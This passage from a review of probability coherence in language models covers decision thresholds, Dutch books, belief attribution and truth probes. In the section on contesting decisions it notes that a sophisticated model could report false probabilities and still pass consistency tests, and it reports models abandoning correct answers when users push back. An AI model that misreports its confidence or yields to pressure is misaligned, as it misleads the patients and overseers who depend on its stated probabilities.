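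| Probability of disease | Expected loss with the test | Expected loss without it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85 | 60 | No test |
| 0.30 | 70 | 120 | Test |

If the evidence supports a probability of 0.30, leaving out the test costs an extra 50 per patient on average. If it supports 0.15, ordering the test costs an extra 25. With these costs, a wrong choice costs 500 times the difference between the correct probability and 0.20.

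Some incoherence does not affect what a system does. A model that gives 0.02 to "present" and 0.90 to "absent" is incoherent, because the second answer implies a probability of 0.10 for "present". But if the system's threshold is above 0.10, it takes the same action with either number.

Adjusting the probabilities to sum to 1 may not settle what to do, because the decision can depend on the method of adjustment. The answers 0.15 for disease and 0.70 for no disease sum to 0.85. Adding half the shortfall to each raises the probability of disease to 0.225, so the program orders the test. Dividing each by 0.85 raises it to only 0.176, so the program doesn't order the test.

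The calculation also assumes that the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Suppose the program is meant to refer frail patients, and some patients are borderline. If a model gives 0.15 to "frail" and 0.70 to "not frail", the missing 0.15 may be the probability that the patient is borderline, which Field's theory allows. Ignoring borderline cases and using the same costs as before, the expected loss is 70 with a referral and 60 without one. If failing to refer a borderline patient costs 200 and referring one costs nothing, the loss without a referral rises to 60 + 0.15 × 200 = 90, and the program should refer. The probabilities don't determine the cost of failing to refer a borderline patient, so someone has to choose it.

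The position of a system's threshold for acting affects how often incoherence changes the action. In Li and colleagues' test, the sum of Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.142 when its probability for the claim was within 0.2 of 0.5, but by only 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. A threshold near 0.5 is therefore riskier for Jev than one near 0 or 1. For Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, the average difference was 0.272 even for its most confident answers, so they had no similarly safe region.

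### Multiplying, adding and comparing probabilities

A program that multiplies probabilities also compounds their relative errors. Suppose a plan works only if five steps succeed in turn, and a model gives each step a 0.9 chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. When asked for the chance of failure instead, the model gives 0.2, which implies a 0.8 chance of success. The plan's overall chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, using the first set of answers and 0.8⁵, or 0.33, using the second. The gap of 0.10 at each step grows to 0.26 for the whole plan. If the program proceeds only when success is more likely than not, its decision depends on which set of answers it uses.

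A program that adds a model's probabilities can overestimate a cost when they sum to more than 1. Jev gave three mutually exclusive labels an average probability of 0.38 each. Suppose an insurer's program got these probabilities for three possible causes of damage to a house, exactly one of which was the real cause, and repairs would cost 10,000 whatever the cause. The program would set aside 3 × 0.38 × 10,000 = 11,400 for repairs that were certain to cost 10,000.

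Comparing two probabilities is unreliable when the difference between them is small. If a model gives a patient a 0.74 chance of recovery with a drug and 0.70 without it, an error of 0.05 in one of these numbers can change whether the drug appears to help or harm. Equal errors in both numbers would cancel out, which is a reason to word both questions in the same way. But errors aren't always equal, and Qwen's stated probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to more than 1 in some cases and less than 1 in others.

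### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

In the hospital example, a program compares the model's number with a threshold. In other systems, the model chooses the action itself, and its stated probability may then have little to do with its choice.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' bets match their probabilities. For 366 open Metaculus questions, they obtained probabilities from seven models, both as written numbers and from token probabilities. In a separate prompt, they showed each model a market price and asked it to bet up to $100 in line with its own estimate.

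The best bet depends on how the bettor values money. In one version, the models had to maximise their expected winnings, which means staking everything on the side that looks underpriced. In the other, they had to maximise the expected logarithm of their money, which makes each doubling equally valuable. In that version, the best fraction to bet on "yes" is (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), where *p* is the model's probability and *m* is the market's. If *p* is 0.35 and *m* is 0.25, the model should bet 0.10/0.75 of its money, or $13.30.

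With logarithmic utility, most models would have been closer to the best bet if they had bet nothing. No model in any version chose the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and strong models such as the GPT series often chose the wrong side more than half the time. The models could usually do the calculation. When Pal and colleagues asked for bets on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75, six of the seven models always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models always bet the right amount.

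A model that bet at random would choose the right side half the time, so doing worse than that suggests a systematic influence. The prompt may be one such influence, because the sample prompt for the Metaculus bets includes a worked example of a bet on "yes" but none of a bet on "no", whereas the one for the coin includes both. The models may also have reached new estimates when they reasoned about the bet. But moving an estimate part of the way towards the market price can't explain the mismatches, because that would make the best bet smaller without changing its side.

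Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, did not need to specify how a model should value outcomes. They gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout 200 cases in each of four medical tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each model stated the probability of a condition in one session and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

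If a model's stated probability includes everything it has inferred about a patient's condition, then its decision shouldn't help someone who already knows that probability predict the true diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.20 probability of having a disease, and 20 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 30 patients, and 15 of those 30 have it, compared with 5 of the other 70. Its decisions therefore contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

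All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but many of the failures were small. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict the diagnosis reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. Two of those smaller averages were too uncertain to distinguish from 0. Rounding may explain part of the effect. If a model writes 0.20 whether its credence is 0.18 or 0.22, its decision can show which side of a threshold the credence was on.

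Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted towards diagnosing the condition as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly violated this pattern in only one, Llama on fever. In a separate check, the models' probabilities were often incoherent, and the models that did well on the decision tests weren't necessarily more coherent. A model can therefore act in line with a stated probability that conflicts with its other probabilities.

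Smolin and Wilder's results, published in September 2026, are more favourable to recent models. They gave nine models 500 cases on each of three subjects: kidney disease, the outcomes of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden opponent. Each model answered 16 prompts per case, three asking for a probability in some form and 13 for a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability provided over 90% of this predictive power in the best models.

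They also presented the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, as costs for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra switched from one action to the other at close to the instructed threshold in all three. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the presentation, and often needed a higher probability before they would bet.

Other experiments had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions to accept or refuse contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success the models stated. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models' stated beliefs correlated well with the options they selected.

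The evidence therefore suggests that today's strongest models usually act in line with the probabilities they state. Pal's models were older, and betting on open questions may be harder than the decisions Smolin and Wilder tested. But Smolin and Wilder's three probability questions covered only the event, not its negation. A model could act on its stated probability of 0.15 for the event and still give 0.70 to "absent" in another session.

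Long tasks add a further difficulty because the model must revise its probabilities as evidence arrives. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' revisions during games moved further from those Bayes' rule requires as play continued. Pal and colleagues showed models part of a patient's medical record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. For every model except GPT-4o, the token probabilities predicted the diagnosis less accurately with the full record.

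### Exploitation by bets and trades

If the hospital's model had to sell bets at its stated probabilities, a bettor could buy one on "present" for 0.15 and one on "absent" for 0.70, then collect 1.00, for a profit of 0.15. Andrews reports that Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper showed in 2025 that real models' probabilities and preferences can be exploited this way, through Dutch books and "money pumps", and that they proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards.

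A money pump exploits circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A (Gustafsson 2022). Suppose a travel program has these preferences among three flights and holds a ticket for A. It will exchange A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small fee to exchange B for A. It then holds its original ticket but has less money, and the seller can repeat the cycle.

Critics reply that a rational agent could avoid a money pump by looking ahead or sticking to a plan. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple version, but he describes others that work against agents who look ahead and argues that sticking to a plan creates its own problems. A program that handles each offer in a new session is more vulnerable anyway, because without a record of its earlier trades it can't tell that it is trading in a circle.

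Removing Dutch books wouldn't remove money pumps, since a model can have coherent probabilities and still have circular preferences. Andrews adds that a model could have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to combine them when choosing. He proposes testing whether one probability distribution and one way of valuing money could explain all of a model's choices between investments. In August 2026, he knew of no such test on a language model.

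### The case that incoherence matters little

Nobody is betting against most models. Andrews and Sarkar describe the profits they calculate as a measure of incoherence rather than money anyone could earn, because nobody can trade on the forecasts. But the hospital loses money even when nobody bets against it. Someone who can influence the wording of a question can also exploit the incoherence without a betting market. For example, a clinic that wants more tests could phrase the question in terms of absence.

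Many systems ask only one fixed question, which avoids conflicting answers and makes the treatment of similar patients more consistent, but doesn't make the answer right. Suppose that for each of 1,000 patients, a model gives a probability of 0.15 when asked whether a condition is present and 0.70 when asked whether it is absent, and the evidence supports a 0.30 probability that it is present. If half the clinics ask about presence and half about absence, 500 patients go without a test they should have, at an expected extra cost of 25,000. If every clinic asks about presence, the expected extra cost is 50,000. If every clinic asks about absence, it is zero, but the hospital can't tell from the answers which question to choose.

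The hospital can use outcomes to adjust its threshold. If 30% of the patients for whom the model gives 0.15 turn out to have the disease, the hospital can lower the threshold for that question, and the inconsistency with the other question then does little harm. This works well for routine decisions with prompt feedback, but it doesn't help with claims that may stay unsettled for decades. The rest of the prompt may also vary when the question's wording stays the same, and Andrews and Sarkar found that even an irrelevant remark about coffee made a model's forecasts less coherent.

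A coherent model can also be wrong and lead the hospital to the same mistake. Checking coherence is still useful because it can show the minimum size of an error. If two answers imply probabilities of 0.15 and 0.30 for a claim that is either true or false, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.075 or more, whatever the correct probability is. More coherent models also tend to forecast more accurately, though not necessarily because they are coherent.

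### Can people contest the decision?

Freedman and Toni argue that automated decisions are trustworthy and open to challenge only if they come with a faithful account of the system's reasoning. They add that in most real settings, an effective account would have to include probabilities.

Whether a model's stated probability reflects the actual basis for a decision depends on how the system uses it. If a program compares the model's probability of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.20 and refuses a test, 0.15 is the actual reason for the refusal, however incoherent the model is. If the model makes the decision itself and states a probability separately, that probability may omit some of what influenced the decision, as in Yamin and colleagues' tests. Even passing those tests wouldn't prove that the stated probability was sincere, because, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sophisticated enough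 model could report false probabilities and still pass.

A faithful number may also be a poor basis for an appeal. A patient who learns that the hospital refused a test because the model gave a probability of 0.15 could point out that, when the model is asked whether the disease is absent, its answer implies a 0.30 probability that it is present. The hospital would then need a reason to prefer its own wording. Freedman and Toni also want a consistent set of probabilities so that a system can take account of new evidence and, if necessary, overturn its conclusion. An appeal requires this if the patient shows, for example, that the record left out a family history of the disease. The diabetes experiment suggests that older models, at least, were bad at such revisions.

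Models also change their answers when challenged without evidence. Pal and colleagues asked models questions on four subjects and then challenged the answers, for example by saying that the answer was incorrect. On average, GPT-4o kept 77% of its correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 61% and 27%. A consistent model would keep its confident answers more often than its less confident ones. GPT-4o mostly did, but on a set of factual questions Llama 3.1 8B tended to keep its confident answers less often. If such a model decided a patient's appeal, the appeal could succeed because the patient persisted.

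Freedman and Toni's claim is strongest for decisions that depend on a probability threshold. It is weaker for other decisions, because a patient who doesn't know any probability can still object that the hospital used someone else's record or broke its own rules. In decisions about unsettled claims, the probability is often the main point in dispute, and the person affected needs to know both what it is and how much it changes with the wording.

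### Practices for decision systems

Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different question forms in one decision rule. Using a single form prevents two similar patients from being treated differently because one program asked whether a condition was present and another asked whether it was absent. It does not remove bias in the chosen form or the effects of other changes to the prompt.

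If exactly one of several diagnoses must be right, asking for the whole distribution in one question can prevent the insurer's mistake of setting aside 11,400 for a bill of 10,000. The program should check that the probabilities add up to 1, since a chat model can still write numbers that don't. The list of options must also be complete, with "neither" or "borderline" included where the claims may lack a truth value. Even then, a total of 1 doesn't show that the probability is split correctly among the options. Jev's multiple-choice answers disagreed with its answers about single labels, and the answers don't show which are better.

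TypeSafe advises users of Jev not to carry a threshold from one format to another, and Li and colleagues' results support this advice. Suppose a hospital wants to test patients whose risk of a disease is at least 20%. It finds that 20% of patients have the disease when the model gives 0.12 to "present", so it sets its threshold at 0.12. If it then switches to a multiple-choice question that doesn't underestimate risk and keeps the same threshold, it will order tests for patients whose risk is only slightly above 12%. Setting a new threshold for each format solves this problem, but only where the hospital can learn the outcomes.

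**Audit with linked questions.** An evaluator can ask the model about both presence and absence in a sample of cases and count how often the recommended action changes. This count is more useful to the hospital than the average miss, because small misses near the threshold can change the action while large ones elsewhere may not. The program can send cases with conflicting recommendations to a doctor. Such audits can be cheap, since Li and colleagues' 3,360 requests to Jev cost less than eight US cents. The audits can't detect a model that is coherent but wrong, or identify which of two conflicting answers to correct.

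The most direct way to connect a model's probability to an action is to have a program apply the threshold, as in the hospital example. If the model must choose the action itself, Pal and colleagues suggest having it state its probability first. Smolin and Wilder's results give this some support. They had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for probabilities and decisions. The probability and the decision usually predicted each other better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. But about half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from differences between pieces of reasoning, so a probability and a decision can agree in one session and both change in the next.

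## Do these failures show that models lack beliefs?

These failures don't show that models lack beliefs. A model could have coherent beliefs that its answers don't accurately reflect, or it could have incoherent beliefs, as people often do. Incoherence would be good evidence against belief only if the model's answers were so disorderly that attributing beliefs to it didn't help predict them. Researchers have also looked for beliefs inside models, but they can't yet show that they are measuring credences.

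### Two assumptions behind a failed check

The argument that models lack beliefs is that if a model had credences, they would be coherent and its answers would report them. Its answers are incoherent, so on this argument it has no credences.

These failures don't show that models lack beliefs. They show only that a model's credences are incoherent or that its answers misreport them. In Matta and colleagues' terms, a failed check refutes the combination of two assumptions, that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the readout reports them faithfully, but either one could still be true. If a model has credences of 0.55 that Mars once had life and 0.45 that it didn't, and the readout adds 0.15 to every credence, the answers will be 0.7 and 0.6. These add up to 1.3, even though the credences are coherent.

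Paraphrases help to separate the two assumptions. A credence is about a claim, whatever the wording, so a faithful readout should give the same number for "Mars once had life" and "There was once life on Mars". If a readout passes this test and the answers still break the rules of probability, Matta and colleagues attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs. They rightly call this only a "partial attribution", because the readout that adds 0.15 would pass every paraphrase test, as would one that always returned 1. A faithful readout could also fail the test if the model's credence depends on the wording.

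Matta and colleagues' results don't meet their own standard. The model's stated confidence and its token probabilities for "True" hardly changed when they paraphrased a question, but mainly because both were almost always extreme. Both measures also differed widely between answers with the same meaning. The share of replies that agreed shifted by an average of 0.163 between paraphrases. No measure passed both tests, so the results don't support their conclusion that the model itself is incoherent.

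The argument also assumes that the model has the same beliefs when it gives each answer. Imel and Qi point out that separate requests give a model separate contexts, so the axioms alone don't require its answers to agree. In one conversation, a model might have a credence of 0.7 that there is life on Mars and 0.3 that there isn't. In another, its credences might be 0.4 and 0.6. Each pair is coherent, but an evaluator who combined the first number from one conversation with the second from the other would get 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs changed considerably during reasoning, and suggest that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general.

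Different measures of the same model's confidence disagree, so some must be unfaithful. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four measures in conversations where a user repeated a question, agreed with the answer or disputed it. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when its accuracy didn't, while the token probabilities of its answers often rose. Tran argues that such measures can't all reflect a single underlying confidence. Qwen3.8-27B's stated and token probabilities err in opposite directions, which supports the same conclusion. But one of the measures could still be faithful, so the disagreement doesn't show that models lack beliefs.

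### How much coherence does belief require?

Even if we knew that a model's credences were incoherent, we couldn't conclude that it had none. People were much less coherent than GPT-5 about the 2020 election, but they still had beliefs about it.

One reply is that belief requires some minimum of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought we couldn't attribute any beliefs to someone who lacked it. If someone's answer to whether Paris is in France changed whenever we rephrased the question, we couldn't say what they believed. Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how much coherence is enough, but they think people, though imperfectly coherent, have enough for talk of their beliefs to be useful.

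Interpretationism, a philosophical view, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder don't commit to this view, but their experiment tests whether models meet its standard. The single degree of belief that they inferred for each case predicted the strongest models' answers well, even for subjects and types of decision that they hadn't used to fit their formula. Allowing a second number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

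Their method also shows how a system can be incoherent but predictable. Suppose a model always states its credence accurately but accepts an even-money bet only when that credence is above 0.75. It will give an event a probability of 0.6 and then refuse a favourable bet on it. These responses conflict if the goal is to maximise expected winnings, but we can predict both from the model's credence. Smolin and Wilder found that some weaker models behaved roughly like this.

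Smolin and Wilder's experiment is good evidence that attributing beliefs to the strongest models is useful, at least for the medical, social science and game questions it covered. The finding may not extend to questions about negations, which they didn't ask.

### What philosophers require of a belief

Hofweber and colleagues think a state's purpose determines whether it is a belief. A false belief is defective because beliefs are supposed to be true, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a head chef when you aren't. They argue that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text, so these states aren't beliefs even if they represent the world. Further training for truthfulness can give these states a new purpose and make them beliefs.

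Hofweber and colleagues hold that incoherence doesn't count against having beliefs. They distinguish an *irrational* system, which breaks rules that apply to it, from an *arational* one, such as a toaster, to which the rules don't apply. They treat complementarity, the requirement that credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, as a rule that credences ought to obey, not as part of what a credence is. A model trained for truthfulness whose credences summed to 1.3 would be irrational, but it would still have credences.

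They add that incoherence in such a model is hard to interpret because it may come from contradictions in the text that the model first learned to predict. To distinguish that cause from a failure of rationality, researchers would have to control how inconsistent the training text was. Hofweber and colleagues report that in a related experiment of this kind, a model's probabilities reflected how incoherent its training text was.

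One proposal defines a model's credence in a claim as the probability that it agrees with the claim rather than disagrees, counting every way of expressing either answer. This makes one measure of credence accurate by definition. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject this kind of definition because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express attitudes to the claim, and because different wordings of the same question give different results. The definition also fails for a model trained to choose the best single reply. If a coin had a 0.7 chance of heads, such a model would almost always agree that it will land heads, so its credence by this definition would be near 1, even if it wrote "0.7" when asked for the probability and bet accordingly.

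Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. These researchers want models to be honest about their confidence, and a model that merely imitated a well-calibrated person could give good probabilities without being honest about its own confidence. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but think the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model finds its way around a simulated environment using text commands, but so might statistical patterns in language. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them accurately. This is a reason to doubt that either coherent or incoherent answers can settle whether a model has beliefs.

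Herrmann and Levinstein are more open to beliefs in models trained only on text. A system's goal, they argue, doesn't tell us how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people form true beliefs because true beliefs are useful. A text predictor might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. They propose four requirements for a belief-like internal state:

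- **Accuracy:** it should usually match the truth on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
- **Coherence:** it should roughly obey logic and probability, and extend to combinations of claims.
- **Uniformity:** researchers should be able to read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it when producing text. If researchers altered the state that represents "umbrellas keep people dry", the model should give worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

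A state can meet each requirement for belief to varying degrees, so some incoherence weakens the case for belief without defeating it. Coherence alone isn't enough to show belief, because other properties, such as being true and easy to verify, have much the same logical structure as truth.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers look for such states in a model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. A probe is a small separate program that estimates something about the text from the activations alone. To build a truth probe, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record its activations, and fit a formula that separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones.

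The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight and add the results. If a model had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the weights were 0.5 and −0.3, the score would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A standard formula, 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)), would turn this into 0.67, but being between 0 and 1 doesn't make that number a credence.

A probe can learn something that merely coincides with truth in its training statements. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In Tran's later experiment, a probe fitted to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers gave higher scores later in the conversation both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The probe seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer, although this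 pattern didn't hold on new questions in four of the six models.

### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe with a third category for statements on which a model has too little information. They used 22,655 statements, about half of them negated:

| Subject | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
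| Locations of cities | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Uses of medicines | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Definitions of words | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The names in the "neither" statements are invented, so a model is very unlikely to have learned anything about them. These statements differ from borderline cases, in which we may know all the relevant facts, and from claims about life on Mars, for which there is some evidence. The probe might classify a statement as "neither" just because its names are unfamiliar.

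Many earlier probes examined only the last token of a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL, searches all the tokens for the ones that best indicate whether the statement is true. It fits three probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and combines their scores into three probabilities that sum to 1. It also uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that includes the correct one at least as often as a chosen rate. If the set contains more than one label, the prediction is uncertain.

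Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence. When asked directly, the models tended to choose one label too often. sAwMIL classified the statements more reliably than either approach and was the most accurate of the methods on subjects outside its training data.

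The researchers also tested whether the models used the directions the probes had found. They changed the activations partway through a statement, such as after "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more this affected the probability of the correct continuation, "Latvia", than that of a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.411 for an earlier probe that allowed for negation, and 0.155 for one based on average activations. The activations therefore influence what the models write. But "Latvia" is a much more natural continuation than a random word, so the change may have affected how plausible the model found the text rather than what it took to be true. A false but plausible country would have been a better comparison. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its truth probes may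 track likelihood instead of belief.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites. If they did, the directions for "true" and "false" would lie on one line and have an effective rank of about 1, but the average for the sAwMIL probe was 1.93 out of a possible 2. This suggests that "neither" isn't just a midpoint between true and false. But it may show little else about truth, because any three equally distinct categories could give the same result. If the categories were the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions from the centre to two of the corners would also have an effective rank of 1.93, by the usual definition.

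### When would a probe's output be a credence?

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a model's stated probabilities on forecasting questions with the output of a probe trained to predict whether the model's answers were correct. The calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The paper interprets this to mean that the probe recovers a well-calibrated confidence that the model distorts when it states a number, but good calibration isn't enough to show that the model has beliefs.

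But a probe trained to predict which answers were correct could be well calibrated even if the model had no such confidence. If you learn that a friend is right 60% of the time when she hesitates, you can give her hesitant answers a calibrated probability of 0.6, but that is *your* credence, and she may be certain of every answer.

A better case for calling a probe's output a credence would combine Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements with evidence that the output measures how strongly the model believes a claim. Keeling and Street point out that a model might represent whether a claim is true without representing how confident the model is in it. They add that a probe could predict truth from something like a desire, if the model's desires correlated with the truth.

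In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested the coherence requirement directly by applying sAwMIL to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using the same three subjects. For each pair of claims, they obtained probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" for each claim and for a conditional linking them, such as "Given that Surat is in India, Riga is in Latvia". They then checked whether one probability distribution could have produced all nine numbers.

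At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, but exact coherence is a very strict standard. Dies and colleagues used a theory on which a conditional is "neither" if its condition is false, and otherwise has the same status as its main claim. If the probability that Surat isn't in India is 0, the three numbers for the conditional must therefore exactly equal those for the claim about Riga, and measured probabilities will hardly ever match so precisely.

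The distance from coherence is more informative. The typical change needed to make the numbers coherent was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. These changes are small, but that may not be because the models' beliefs are nearly coherent. Dies and colleagues labelled the conditionals used for training according to the same theory they used to measure coherence, so a probe that learned to predict the labels well would look nearly coherent whatever the model believed. They warn that the probe's outputs are estimates of the model's credences, not direct observations.

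The outputs had some connection with behaviour. Dies and colleagues call a belief stable if it remains probable enough given the other claims that the model doesn't reject. They compared beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model about each one three times. On average, the model's answers changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was clearly above zero in only 11.

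None of these probe studies tested coherence on claims like the one about Mars. Researchers could do so by training a probe on settled claims, applying it to unsettled claims and their negations, and then altering the activations it reads. If those activations encode a credence, altering them to raise the probe's output for "Mars once had life" should also raise the model's stated probability for that claim, lower it for the negation, and change the model's bets to match.
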